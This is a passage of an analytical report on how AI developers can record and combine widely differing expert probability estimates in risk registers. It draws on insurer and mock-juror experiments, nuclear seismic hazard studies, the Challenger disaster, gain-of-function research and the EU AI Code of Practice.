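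| Hazard | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Insurers charged about 25% more for the agreed range than for the single figure, and 30% more when the estimates conflicted. The 4.5% difference between range and conflict could easily be chance. Cabantous and colleagues had expected a larger difference because French actuaries had charged more for conflict in Cabantous's earlier work. For house fires, the insurers charged 8% less for conflict than for the range, a difference that was just statistically significant. They charged more for conflict for floods and hurricanes, but not significantly more.

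Averaging may explain some of the increase over the single figure. The 1% in the first version is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, while their arithmetic mean is 1.25%. An insurer who combined them with the linear pool would expect to pay out $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, and would charge 25% more even without disliking uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they used $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the corrected figure, insurers charged an average of $632 above the expected loss for the single probability, about $857 for the range and about $823 for the conflict. Some aversion to uncertainty seems to remain, though less than they reported.

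The median premiums suggest that many insurers paid special attention to the higher estimate. The median was $1,000 for the single figure, $1,500 for the range and $1,925 for the conflict. The conflict median is close to $2,000, the expected loss if the firm that said 2% was right. Executives who reasoned the same way about the five-expert case would give A's estimate most of the weight, much as the worst-case rule does.

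Extrapolating to disagreements that span orders of magnitude is risky. The two firms' estimates differed by a factor of four, and someone who takes a fourfold difference seriously might dismiss an estimate a thousand times higher than another. The insurers were volunteers recruited through trade associations, and they set hypothetical prices without colleagues, a budget or the firms' reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that experienced professionals change their prices when the experts are uncertain, but weak evidence about whether a register should contain a range or separate estimates, since the insurers treated those two almost alike.

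### Whether ranges and disagreement lower trust

The insurers also rated the modelling firms, and the results give little support to the fear that a range will make a company's experts look incompetent. This fear may lead companies to prefer a single figure.

| Hazard | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | 100% | 79% | 60% |
| Flood | 88% | 85% | 76% |
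| Hurricane | 66% | 80% | 69% |
| All three | 84% | 81% | 69% |

*Share of insurers who considered both firms competent*

Overall, the range reduced trust in the firms by about three percentage points, and open disagreement reduced it by about 15. Nearly all the clear evidence of lost trust comes from the estimates for house fires, where 44% of insurers who saw conflicting estimates agreed that at least one firm had not done its work very well, compared with 17% of those who saw the range. An auditor might draw the same conclusion from a register with widely separated estimates, although auditors, unlike these insurers, normally have records of the experts' work.

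For hurricanes, the firms that agreed on exactly 1% received the lowest competence ratings, and 52% of insurers thought those estimates were unusual. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers expect precise agreement about fires because fire data is plentiful, but know that hurricane forecasts depend on the choice of climate model. Each figure for a single hazard comes from fewer than 30 people, and the differences for hurricanes could be due to chance. Still, unprecedented AI hazards are more like hurricanes than house fires in this respect, and executives who know the field might reasonably be suspicious of a panel that agreed on one precise number.

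Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) examined why disagreement affects readers. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, they gave 100 adults in the United States and Britain forecasts from pairs of bloggers about a medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones. One group saw both bloggers give a 30% to 70% chance of a good result, while the second group saw one blogger say 30% and the other say 70%. People who saw the conflict rated the bloggers as less credible and had a weaker preference for the option on offer.

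A second experiment linked the weaker preference to the loss of credibility and to a greater feeling of uncertainty. In a third, Zhu and colleagues counteracted the loss of credibility, and the effect of the conflict on people's preferences shrank. A company that records separate estimates might achieve something similar by listing each expert's qualifications, interests and reasons beside the number. However, five carefully chosen experts would start with more credibility than anonymous bloggers, so they might have less to regain. The results also may not carry over to a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, because all four scenarios concerned something good, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately avoided low probabilities because people often react differently to vague information about unlikely events.

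How readers respond to conflicting estimates also depends on the comparison they have to make. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. It made no difference to their choices whether they learned about the uncertain payment through a range or through conflicting sources. But when they had to choose between two lotteries that differed only in this respect, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting sources.

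An executive who reads one register entry at a time is closer to the first situation, while one who compares entries to divide a budget is closer to the second. If one department records ranges and another records separate estimates, the executive may treat their hazards differently only because the formats differ. A company can avoid this by using the same format for every entry.

### Words such as "unlikely"

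The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-studied vocabulary for probabilities, with a numerical range assigned to each term. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In a study published in 2014, researchers asked 10,000 people in 24 countries what such terms meant in sentences from IPCC reports. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted them as the IPCC intended. People tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

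The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but most participants took it to mean around 70%, according to the university news site Fordham Now. Printing the correct numerical range beside the words raised the overall share of correct interpretations from 27% to 40% and doubled it for the most extreme terms, but most interpretations were still wrong.

If a register used these terms, readers' disagreement about what they mean would add to the experts' disagreement about the risk. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people think an "unlikely" event has a 5% chance of happening and others think 50%. In the five-expert case, where the mitigation is worth $9 billion multiplied by the probability of an attack, a reader who assumed 5% would value it at $450 million and one who assumed 50% would value it at $4.5 billion. Even $450 million is five times the mitigation's value under A's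 estimate. "Very unlikely" would be more accurate, but it would hide the experts' disagreement because it covers all five estimates.

Readers' misunderstandings also depend on their opinions. One of the 2014 study's authors said that people's views affected what they thought the terms meant. If the same happens inside a company, an executive keen to release a model could read "unlikely" as a much smaller number than a colleague who opposes the release, and neither would notice the difference.

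The choice of words may also matter. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for low probabilities. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) argues against this practice and contrasts such terms with positive ones such as "a small probability". Both phrases can describe the same number, but "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that the event won't happen. That seems a poor choice for a risk register, which is meant to make people consider what might happen.

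Budescu (2016), who led the 24-country study, proposed that the panel print a range beside each term and let its authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Budescu argued that this would suit both readers who prefer words and readers who prefer numbers. A company could do the same, though it needs the words less because it can train its staff to use numbers. These surveys tested the general public, so their results apply more to how journalists, jurors or new board members would read a register than to how the people who maintain it would.

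### Mock jurors and companies that calculated

People may also read a register after an accident, when they know that the hazard was real. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), tested whether jurors would punish a company for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the harm it was expected to prevent. He gave 489 jury-eligible Americans a short account of a car maker that had not spent $40 million on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded compensation to the victims' families. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others, and how much to award.

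Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done beforehand. In one account, the company had not analyzed the risk and believed that any risk was insignificant. In another, it had valued each life at $800,000, the amount the courts awarded in compensation. In a third, it had used the US road-safety regulator's figure of $3 million. At either value, the improvement cost more than the combined value of the lives it would save.

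In a sequel with 206 people, Viscusi (2002) tested two more accounts. In one, a staff engineer had made the analysis but the company never used it. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements, and that it had chosen changes that might save more lives at less cost. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the results of both experiments:

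| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Made an analysis but did not use it | 89% | $3 million |
| Used an analysis and explained its purpose | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated its $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company take safety more seriously. Explaining the analysis brought the median award back to $1 million. The share of people who wanted to punish the company also fell from 85% to 76%, but each group in the follow-up had only about 100 members, so this fall could be chance.

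Real verdicts suggest that the reaction also occurs outside experiments. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people were severely burned in a Chevrolet. According to an internal memo, preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, while the plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found Viscusi's result unsurprising given the earlier controversy over the Ford Pinto, in which Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change.

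These were exceptional cases, however. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, reports that Florida's state courts averaged about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998. Only about 7% of them, or fewer than two a year, concerned defective products.

Vidmar also criticises the wider programme of mock-jury research to which Viscusi contributed. Exxon funded most of this research while appealing against a multibillion-dollar punitive award. Many of the experiments gave participants very short case summaries that strongly favoured the plaintiff. One typical summary had eleven sentences for the plaintiff and two for the defence. Real jurors hear the defence's witnesses and debate with each other, and judges can reduce their awards. In other mock trials, awards tended to be smaller when the defence proposed a figure. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the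 awards in Viscusi's experiments, but weaker reasons to doubt the differences between his groups, because every group read a similarly short account.

Another possible explanation for those differences is that participants may have been punishing the companies for knowing about the danger, rather than for doing the analysis. The company that made no analysis thought the risk was insignificant, while the others had put a value on the deaths they expected. In an earlier trial over a General Motors truck, jurors interviewed afterwards kept repeating that "they knew" about the risk. If such knowledge angers jurors, any honest register entry could count against a developer, whether it records one probability or five.

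A developer might respond by leaving the likelihood field empty. Viscusi thinks car makers did something similar, and points out that General Motors' 315-page 2014 report on its faulty ignition switches mentioned no safety analysis of them. This is only suggestive, since a company can neglect safety analysis for many other reasons. Leaving the field empty also might not remove the legal risk, because 85% of Viscusi's participants wanted to punish the company that had made no analysis. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens did, so a judge might react less strongly than a juror to the same document.

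The experiments never varied how the company had recorded a disputed probability. After an attack in the five-expert case, a plaintiff's lawyer could contrast a $15 million mitigation with $10 billion of harm and quote A's warning of 1 in 100. The company could answer that it had recorded the warning, considered it and explained why it gave more weight to the other four experts. Viscusi's sequel suggests that such an explanation might help, and testing this directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could give mock jurors the same attack and decision, and change only whether the register held a pooled figure, a range or all five estimates with their reasons.

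## Cases from nuclear safety, spaceflight and pathogen research

Engineers and officials have already had to make decisions despite disagreements like the one in the five-expert case, about reactors, a nuclear waste site, a spacecraft and laboratory-made viruses. The earthquake studies of American reactors are the most useful example because their sponsors investigated why the experts had disagreed, then funded a procedure for handling such disagreement better.

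### Two earthquake studies of the same power plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard, where one had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. The commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study the 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains and recommended that the industry do an independent study. A group of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to cover 56 of the same sites.

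The Livermore and EPRI studies both estimated how often the ground at each site would shake harder than a given level. This required judgments about how often earthquakes of each size occur in the region and how strongly they shake the ground at a distance. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reports that Livermore asked 11 experts about earthquake frequency and five about ground motion. EPRI grouped its earthquake experts into six teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted three models of ground motion.

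The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean probabilities were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude, while the medians were much closer. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, explains that the largest estimates dominated Livermore's means, as expert A's estimate dominates the linear pool in the five-expert case.

Livermore first tried to explain the gap in 1987, and found that the studies had set different minimum earthquake sizes, used different ground-motion models and treated local soil differently. These technical differences explained why the results differed, but not why competent people with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

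### The fifth ground-motion expert

One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts had a particularly large effect. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), which told the department's own nuclear sites how to use the two studies, calls this person attenuation expert 5. (Attenuation is the weakening of shaking with distance.)

The Department of Energy compared the studies' median probabilities of shaking above 0.2g, or a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. At the typical site, Livermore's median was 1.67 times EPRI's with expert 5 included and 1.06 times without. This is a surprisingly large change for a median, which is supposed to resist outliers. It was possible because Livermore paired every earthquake expert's answers with every ground-motion expert's, so expert 5's model was in a fifth of the pairs.

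The means were even less reliable. A Department of Energy working group found that Livermore's mean was generally above the 85th percentile of Livermore's results. The group concluded that the department should not use either study's mean directly, because it seriously doubted that the highest results described realistic earthquakes. It also suspected, based on the historical record, that some of EPRI's teams had underestimated how often earthquakes occur.

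The Department of Energy's standard was a compromise. It started from the medians of both studies, leaving out expert 5, and the working group then applied a correction factor of 1.65 or 1.80 to approximate a mean. One draft excluded expert 5 and a later draft brought the expert back. A reviewer objected that this raised the resulting ground acceleration by about 25% to 40%, and the final version excluded expert 5 again. The department notes that the expert had changed the model by then.

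When a committee drops an expert after seeing how that expert changes the result, people may suspect that it disliked the result. The department could defend itself because the standard included the results with and without expert 5 and the reasons for the choice. If Livermore had published only a pooled figure, outsiders could not have identified or debated expert 5's influence.

### A badly chosen question

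Expert 5 was only part of the problem. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the Gutenberg-Richter relationship,

log N = a − b × m

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or above, and a and b are constants for the region. In the 1980s Livermore sent its experts questionnaires that asked for a and b, and then for the uncertainty in each.

An invented example shows why this was a mistake. Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. The expert adds that a could be as high as 3.5 and b as low as 0.8. A computer that draws the two values independently will sometimes combine these limits, which implies an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more about every 126 years. The same combination implies about two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or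 more every year, which people in the region would have noticed. The expert would reject this combination immediately, but nobody has asked about it, so such impossible cases stay in the calculation and dominate the mean.

In 1992 Livermore questioned the experts again, in person. It gave them charts of the recorded earthquakes and asked directly how many to expect at two magnitudes, with a range for each. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values hardly changed but their uncertainty fell significantly. The new earthquake rates and new ground-motion estimates together reduced the mean probability of shaking above 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The rates accounted for a factor of about five, and the ground-motion estimates for a factor of one to ten. According to the National Research Council, the two studies' means now differed only by small factors.

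Most of what looked like an enormous disagreement had therefore come from how one laboratory asked its questions. An AI developer could easily repeat the error by asking experts for abstract parameters, such as a growth rate or a "degree of uplift", and multiplying the answers. It would be safer to ask about quantities that experts can compare with records, and to show them what their answers imply before using those answers.

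### Why regulators use means, and the trouble with them

Even after the correction, the mean and the median remained far apart for the rarest events. The table gives Livermore's revised estimates of the yearly probability that the ground at Beaver Valley, a plant in Pennsylvania, will shake harder than each level.

| Peak acceleration | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
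| 0.05g | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 610 |
| 0.25g | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 1g | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

For light shaking, the mean is less than three times the median, but for the most violent shaking it is ten times the median. The ratio of the 85th percentile to the 15th grows from about 40 to nearly 3,800, a wider disagreement than in the five-expert case.

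*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), which adapts the method to electricity grid failures, describes the mean as the regulatory standard in earthquake analysis because it accounts for extreme possibilities. This fits the earlier argument for arithmetic means, which give the overall chance of an event when nobody knows which estimate is right.

The grid study nevertheless prefers the median for explaining its own results. For the most extreme event it considered, the 95th-percentile estimate was 238 times the 5th, mainly because of one uncertain correction in some versions of the model. Revising one doubtful assumption can greatly change a mean that depends on it, as happened with Livermore's.

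The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once used a median rather than a mean to set the design earthquake for new plants. Its *Issue 199* explains that the limit was a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, which the commission derived from the estimated chance that shaking would exceed the design levels at 29 existing plants. In 2004, preliminary results based on newer ground-motion research raised that estimate to 6 or 7 in 100,000. Recalculating the limit by the same method would have loosened the standard for new plants because the estimated risk at existing plants had risen.

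A company with an acceptance criterion of 1 in 2,000 therefore has to specify which statistic the criterion applies to. The Beaver Valley figures show that this choice can change the result by a factor of ten. It also seems unwise to derive the criterion from estimates for products already on sale.

### The 1997 procedure

The commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993, originally to reconcile the two studies, but it wrote a general procedure instead. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that studies disagreed mostly because of how analysts had organised them, and less because of the science.

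The procedure separates roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A proponent argues for one hypothesis or model. An evaluator weighs all the credible hypotheses, including those of opponents, and says how much support each deserves. An integrator combines these evaluations into a single distribution. Resource experts supply specialised knowledge, such as a map of local faults. One person can play several roles but has to know which one they are playing at any moment.

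In the five-expert case, A might first act as a proponent and explain why an attack is fairly likely. As an evaluator, A would also have to consider E's reasons, and might move to 1 in 100, with a substantial chance that the probability is much lower. The original five numbers don't show whether each expert was arguing for one position or weighing all of them.

The integrator aims "to represent the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the wider technical community would have if it had studied the problem. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* that, roughly, the centre is the median of the credible models, the range is how far they extend, and the body is the shape of the distribution within that range. An entry that gave only "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100" would record the range but omit the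 centre and the body.

How much work this takes depends on the level of study:

| Level | What the integrator does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the literature and estimates the community's views alone |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate |
| 4 | Convenes a panel of evaluators, leads their discussions and formally collects their judgments |

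The project leader can choose a different level for each question. A minor question may need only a literature review, while a complex and contentious one may justify a panel.

At level 4, the evaluators first give their own views and then describe what they think the informed community as a whole would say. Budnitz and colleagues hoped the evaluators would agree on the community's views, rather than on their own. They distinguish four kinds of consensus: on one value or model, on one probability distribution, on a distribution that represents the panel, and on a distribution that represents the wider community. The last is potentially the easiest to reach, because people who disagree about the science may still agree about who believes what. In one of the committee's workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would use, but when the committee let them spread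 weights over all the models, their weights were remarkably similar.

The procedure also changes how much weight an outlier gets. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) defines an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout a large region of the United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view a fifth of the total weight. If even the expert agreed that only one specialist in a hundred shared the view, the integrator could reduce its weight to one in a hundred without judging whether it was correct.

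This could change the decision in the five-expert case. If A spoke for only one expert in a hundred, and the other four shared the remaining weight equally, the linear pool would fall from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,600. The mitigation's value would fall from $21.8 million to $5.6 million, so the company would refuse it even at $6 million. But the company couldn't justify giving A so little weight just because A's estimate was the highest. It would also have to show that A couldn't defend the estimate, and that it had surveyed the community well enough to know how rare A's view was.

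The most important rule for accountability may be the one on ownership. Budnitz and colleagues found that earlier studies had spread responsibility so widely that nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result. Their procedure requires each expert to document and answer for their own interpretation, while the integrator answers for the combination and has to explain it to the panel, reviewers and regulators. The committee specifically ruled out an analyst who collects other people's numbers, puts them through a formula and takes no responsibility for the answer, which is much the same as what a risk owner does when pooling five estimates in a spreadsheet.

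### How well the procedure worked

A National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's work and liked the idea of a facilitator who also integrates the experts' views. The panel was less sure that experts can assess the views of a whole community on every relevant question. It also thought that some of the committee's statistical methods were more sophisticated than the data justified, and that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using a formula. The panel had asked for details of the earlier studies from which the committee drew its lessons, and complained that it never got them.

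Hanks and colleagues, whose group included two of the committee's members, acknowledge that the guidelines offer no way to measure whether a study has captured the centre, body and range of the community's views. A facilitator could run every workshop correctly and still misrepresent those views. The procedure also relies on intensive discussion, whereas conventional elicitation tries to keep experts independent. The re-elicitation at Livermore suggests that discussion removes misunderstandings, but it can also spread a mistake.

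Regulators and companies evidently find the procedure's results usable. Federal rules require anyone choosing a reactor's design earthquake to address the uncertainty, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says many studies followed the 1997 guidance over the next 15 years. The Commission has since updated the guidance, adding advice on the cheaper levels and on when to revise an old study. Nobody yet knows whether the procedure's probabilities are accurate for earthquakes expected once in a million years.

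### A volcano under a nuclear waste site

The Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, near several small extinct volcanoes. In 1996 its contractors used a version of the new procedure to ask ten experts how likely molten rock was to break into the repository. The answer mattered legally because the rules let the department ignore any event with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year.

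The contractors combined the ten experts' distributions with equal weights. The mean was about 1 in 67 million a year, just above the cut-off. The middle 90% of the combined distribution ran from about 1 in 1.9 billion to 1 in 20 million. The department kept volcanic disruption in its safety analysis.

A different statistic could have changed the answer. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the same 5th and 95th percentiles would have a mean of about 1 in 76 million, above the cut-off, and a median of about 1 in 190 million, below it. The experts' combined curve may not have had exactly that shape, but with a sharp limit, the choice between mean and median can determine the result. The company in the five-expert case has the same problem because its criterion lies between the linear and logarithmic pools.

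The department included the volcano in its analysis, although it could have dismissed the result as a technicality by arguing that the risk was practically at the limit. Including it was safer and required the analysts to study what an eruption would do. Another panel updated the volcanic estimates in 2008, but the government abandoned the project before regulators had decided whether to license it.

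*Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a separate study at Yucca Mountain, in which leading experts assessed five models of how water seeps into the ground. They had a month to study the material, could ask for more, and received training about overconfidence and other biases. After a good deal of discussion, they still held distinctly different opinions about which models were plausible, which suggests that even a good process can't be relied on to produce agreement.

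### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, the same spread as in the five-expert case. Working engineers gave the high figures and management gave the low ones.

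Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. With better technology and careful inspection, a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed flight must have a probability of success very close to one. Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to one or that it ought to be.

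Estimates for individual parts also differed by orders of magnitude. Engineers at the company that made the main engines put the engines' chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA had no common record that listed these figures together. After engineers found erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets, managers kept approving flights, partly on the grounds that earlier flights with the same problem had landed safely. A seal of this type then failed on Challenger.

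The loss of Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight settled this dispute unusually quickly. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 22% chance of losing at least one shuttle by then. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 0.025%. The accident was therefore nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a rate of about 1 in 68.

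Feynman suggested that the managers either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. These explanations imply very different degrees of blame. A register listing each estimate, its author and the reasons for it would have helped the investigators choose between them, and might have led somebody to ask about the gap between the estimates before the launch.

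The shuttle case also suggests that experts can disagree widely even when they have plenty of data. NASA had records of thousands of rocket flights, but estimates there still differed a thousandfold because one side thought the record didn't apply to its own vehicle. AI developers could make the same argument about incidents at other companies.

### Laboratory-made influenza

In 2011 two research groups reported that they had modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such gain-of-function research would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared it would cause one.

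In 2014, epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published a rough estimate of the chance that a laboratory studying potential pandemic pathogens would start a pandemic in a given year. Records from American high-containment laboratories suggested a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would become infected. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely, and got a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

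Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied in 2015 that an outbreak from his laboratory's work should happen less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is more than 3 million times lower than the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a much larger gap than any in the five-expert case.

The two sides broadly agreed on calculating the risk as the chance of infection multiplied by the chance of spread. They disagreed about which laboratories to compare with and how much additional safeguards reduced the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of high-containment laboratories in general. Fouchier started from his own facility and lowered his estimate further to account for its equipment, vaccinated staff and plans for isolating anyone exposed.

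Multiplying such reductions assumes, as in the earlier examples, that the safeguards fail independently. Five safeguards that each reduce the risk tenfold would then reduce it by a factor of 100,000. But if there is a 1% chance that one cause, such as an infection that nobody notices, defeats all five, they can't reduce it by more than a factor of 100. The assumption about common causes changes the estimated risk a thousandfold, and if the laboratory has had no accidents, its accident record won't show which assumption is right.

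The US government paused funding for much of this research in October 2014 and commissioned a risk assessment from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The firm's 2016 report concentrated on relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous work with a modified virus would be than the same work with an ordinary strain. This avoided part of the dispute, since people who disagree about how often laboratories have accidents may still agree that one virus is ten times as dangerous as another. The comparison also helped identify which experiments needed the most attention. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

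But a ratio isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead. In the five-expert case, all the experts agree that the mitigation would remove 90% of the risk, but they value it at anywhere from $90,000 to $90 million.

### What carries over to AI

Murray and colleagues, whose method for modelling AI risk relies on expert judgment, cite the nuclear industry as a precedent. The comparison is fair in that both fields turn to experts when data run out, but the earthquake experts had two advantages that AI experts lack: a long record of small earthquakes and an accepted formula connecting small earthquakes to large ones. When an expert's answers implied far too many small earthquakes, Livermore could point to the record.

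An AI developer can count minor frauds and failed intrusions, but nobody has established how the frequency of $10 million attacks relates to that of $10 billion attacks. The developer could still ask its experts to estimate both. An expert who sees a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion attack should probably expect several smaller ones first, and the developer could check in a year or two whether they had occurred. This test would be much weaker for a sudden loss of control over an AI system, because there might be no smaller events to count.

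Representing an informed community is also harder in AI risk. Seismology has recognised specialists who share most of their training and data, but people who study AI risk come from machine learning, security, economics and philosophy, and they disagree about who counts as an expert. The rule for outliers depends on knowing how common a view is. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the two groups' estimates did not overlap. A company that recruited its panel from either group could sincerely but wrongly believe that a view from the other group was held by only one expert in a hundred.

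The division of roles needs no historical data and seems easy to adopt. A developer can ask each expert to evaluate the competing arguments as well as give a number, and can name the person responsible for the combined result. The shuttle case suggests that this person should not be the manager who wants the launch, or at least that engineers' estimates should reach the final decision-maker unaltered.

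A full panel for every entry in a register would be too expensive, and the National Research Council expected that only major critical facilities would pay for one. Register owners could use the four levels to decide how much effort each entry gets. If every credible estimate falls on the same side of both the acceptance criterion and the break-even probability, a literature review may be enough. In the five-expert case, the estimates fall on both sides of each threshold, and a wrong decision could waste $15 million or leave a $10 billion risk in place. It would therefore be reasonable to pay for at least a level 3 debate before anyone fills in the likelihood field.

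## Legal duties, company practice and accountability

Companies that build the most advanced AI models are no longer free to leave the likelihood field in a risk register empty. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause, and a companion code lists what they should write down. Two American states have passed narrower laws, and six companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House. None of these rules specifies how to record expert estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Each company therefore chooses its own format, and that choice determines much of what outsiders can find out later.

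### What the EU Code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a developer can meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

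Measure 3.4 requires a developer to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be expressed as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in any other adequate format, in words or numbers. The examples include the word "moderate", a matrix entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. In the five-expert case, the developer could enter "unlikely", "0.001% to 1%" or a distribution with a separate peak for each group of experts. Each entry appears to satisfy the measure, although readers would learn very different things from them.

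The Code is stricter about methods. A signatory has to use "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. It must also be able to justify its choice if asked by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. An official could reasonably ask why a company used the logarithmic pool when the linear pool would have put the risk above the company's acceptance criterion.

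Under Measure 4.1, the developer sets that criterion by defining risk tiers and explaining how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. A developer could therefore estimate a probability under Measure 3.4 but base its decision entirely on the results of capability tests. The experts' disagreement would still matter, because someone has to explain why a model below a given tier is safe enough, but it would no longer appear as a comparison between two numbers.

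The developer must also apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong, and the mitigations may fail. They suggest looking at how accurate similar assessments have been, which is difficult for hazards that have never occurred. They do not say how large the margin should be.

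Suppose the company in the five-expert case chose a tenfold margin, so that its estimate had to be no higher than 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 2,000. All three main pooled figures met the original limit after mitigation, but only the logarithmic pool, at about 1 in 25,000, meets the stricter one. The median is 1 in 10,000 and the linear pool about 1 in 4,100, so the choice of pooling rule again determines whether the company passes. A company that already uses its most worried expert's figure should also check whether a further margin counts the same uncertainty twice.

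Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the report to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, which margins the developer used and how it decided to proceed. The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer has grounds to update the report.

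This may be the most useful requirement for a company whose experts disagree. If the company proceeds because it finds D and E more convincing than A, it could write that its justification fails if skilled testers complete the attack with the model's help. A's warning would then have a practical effect even though the company had rejected A's number. A pooled figure gives much less guidance about which event should make the company reconsider.

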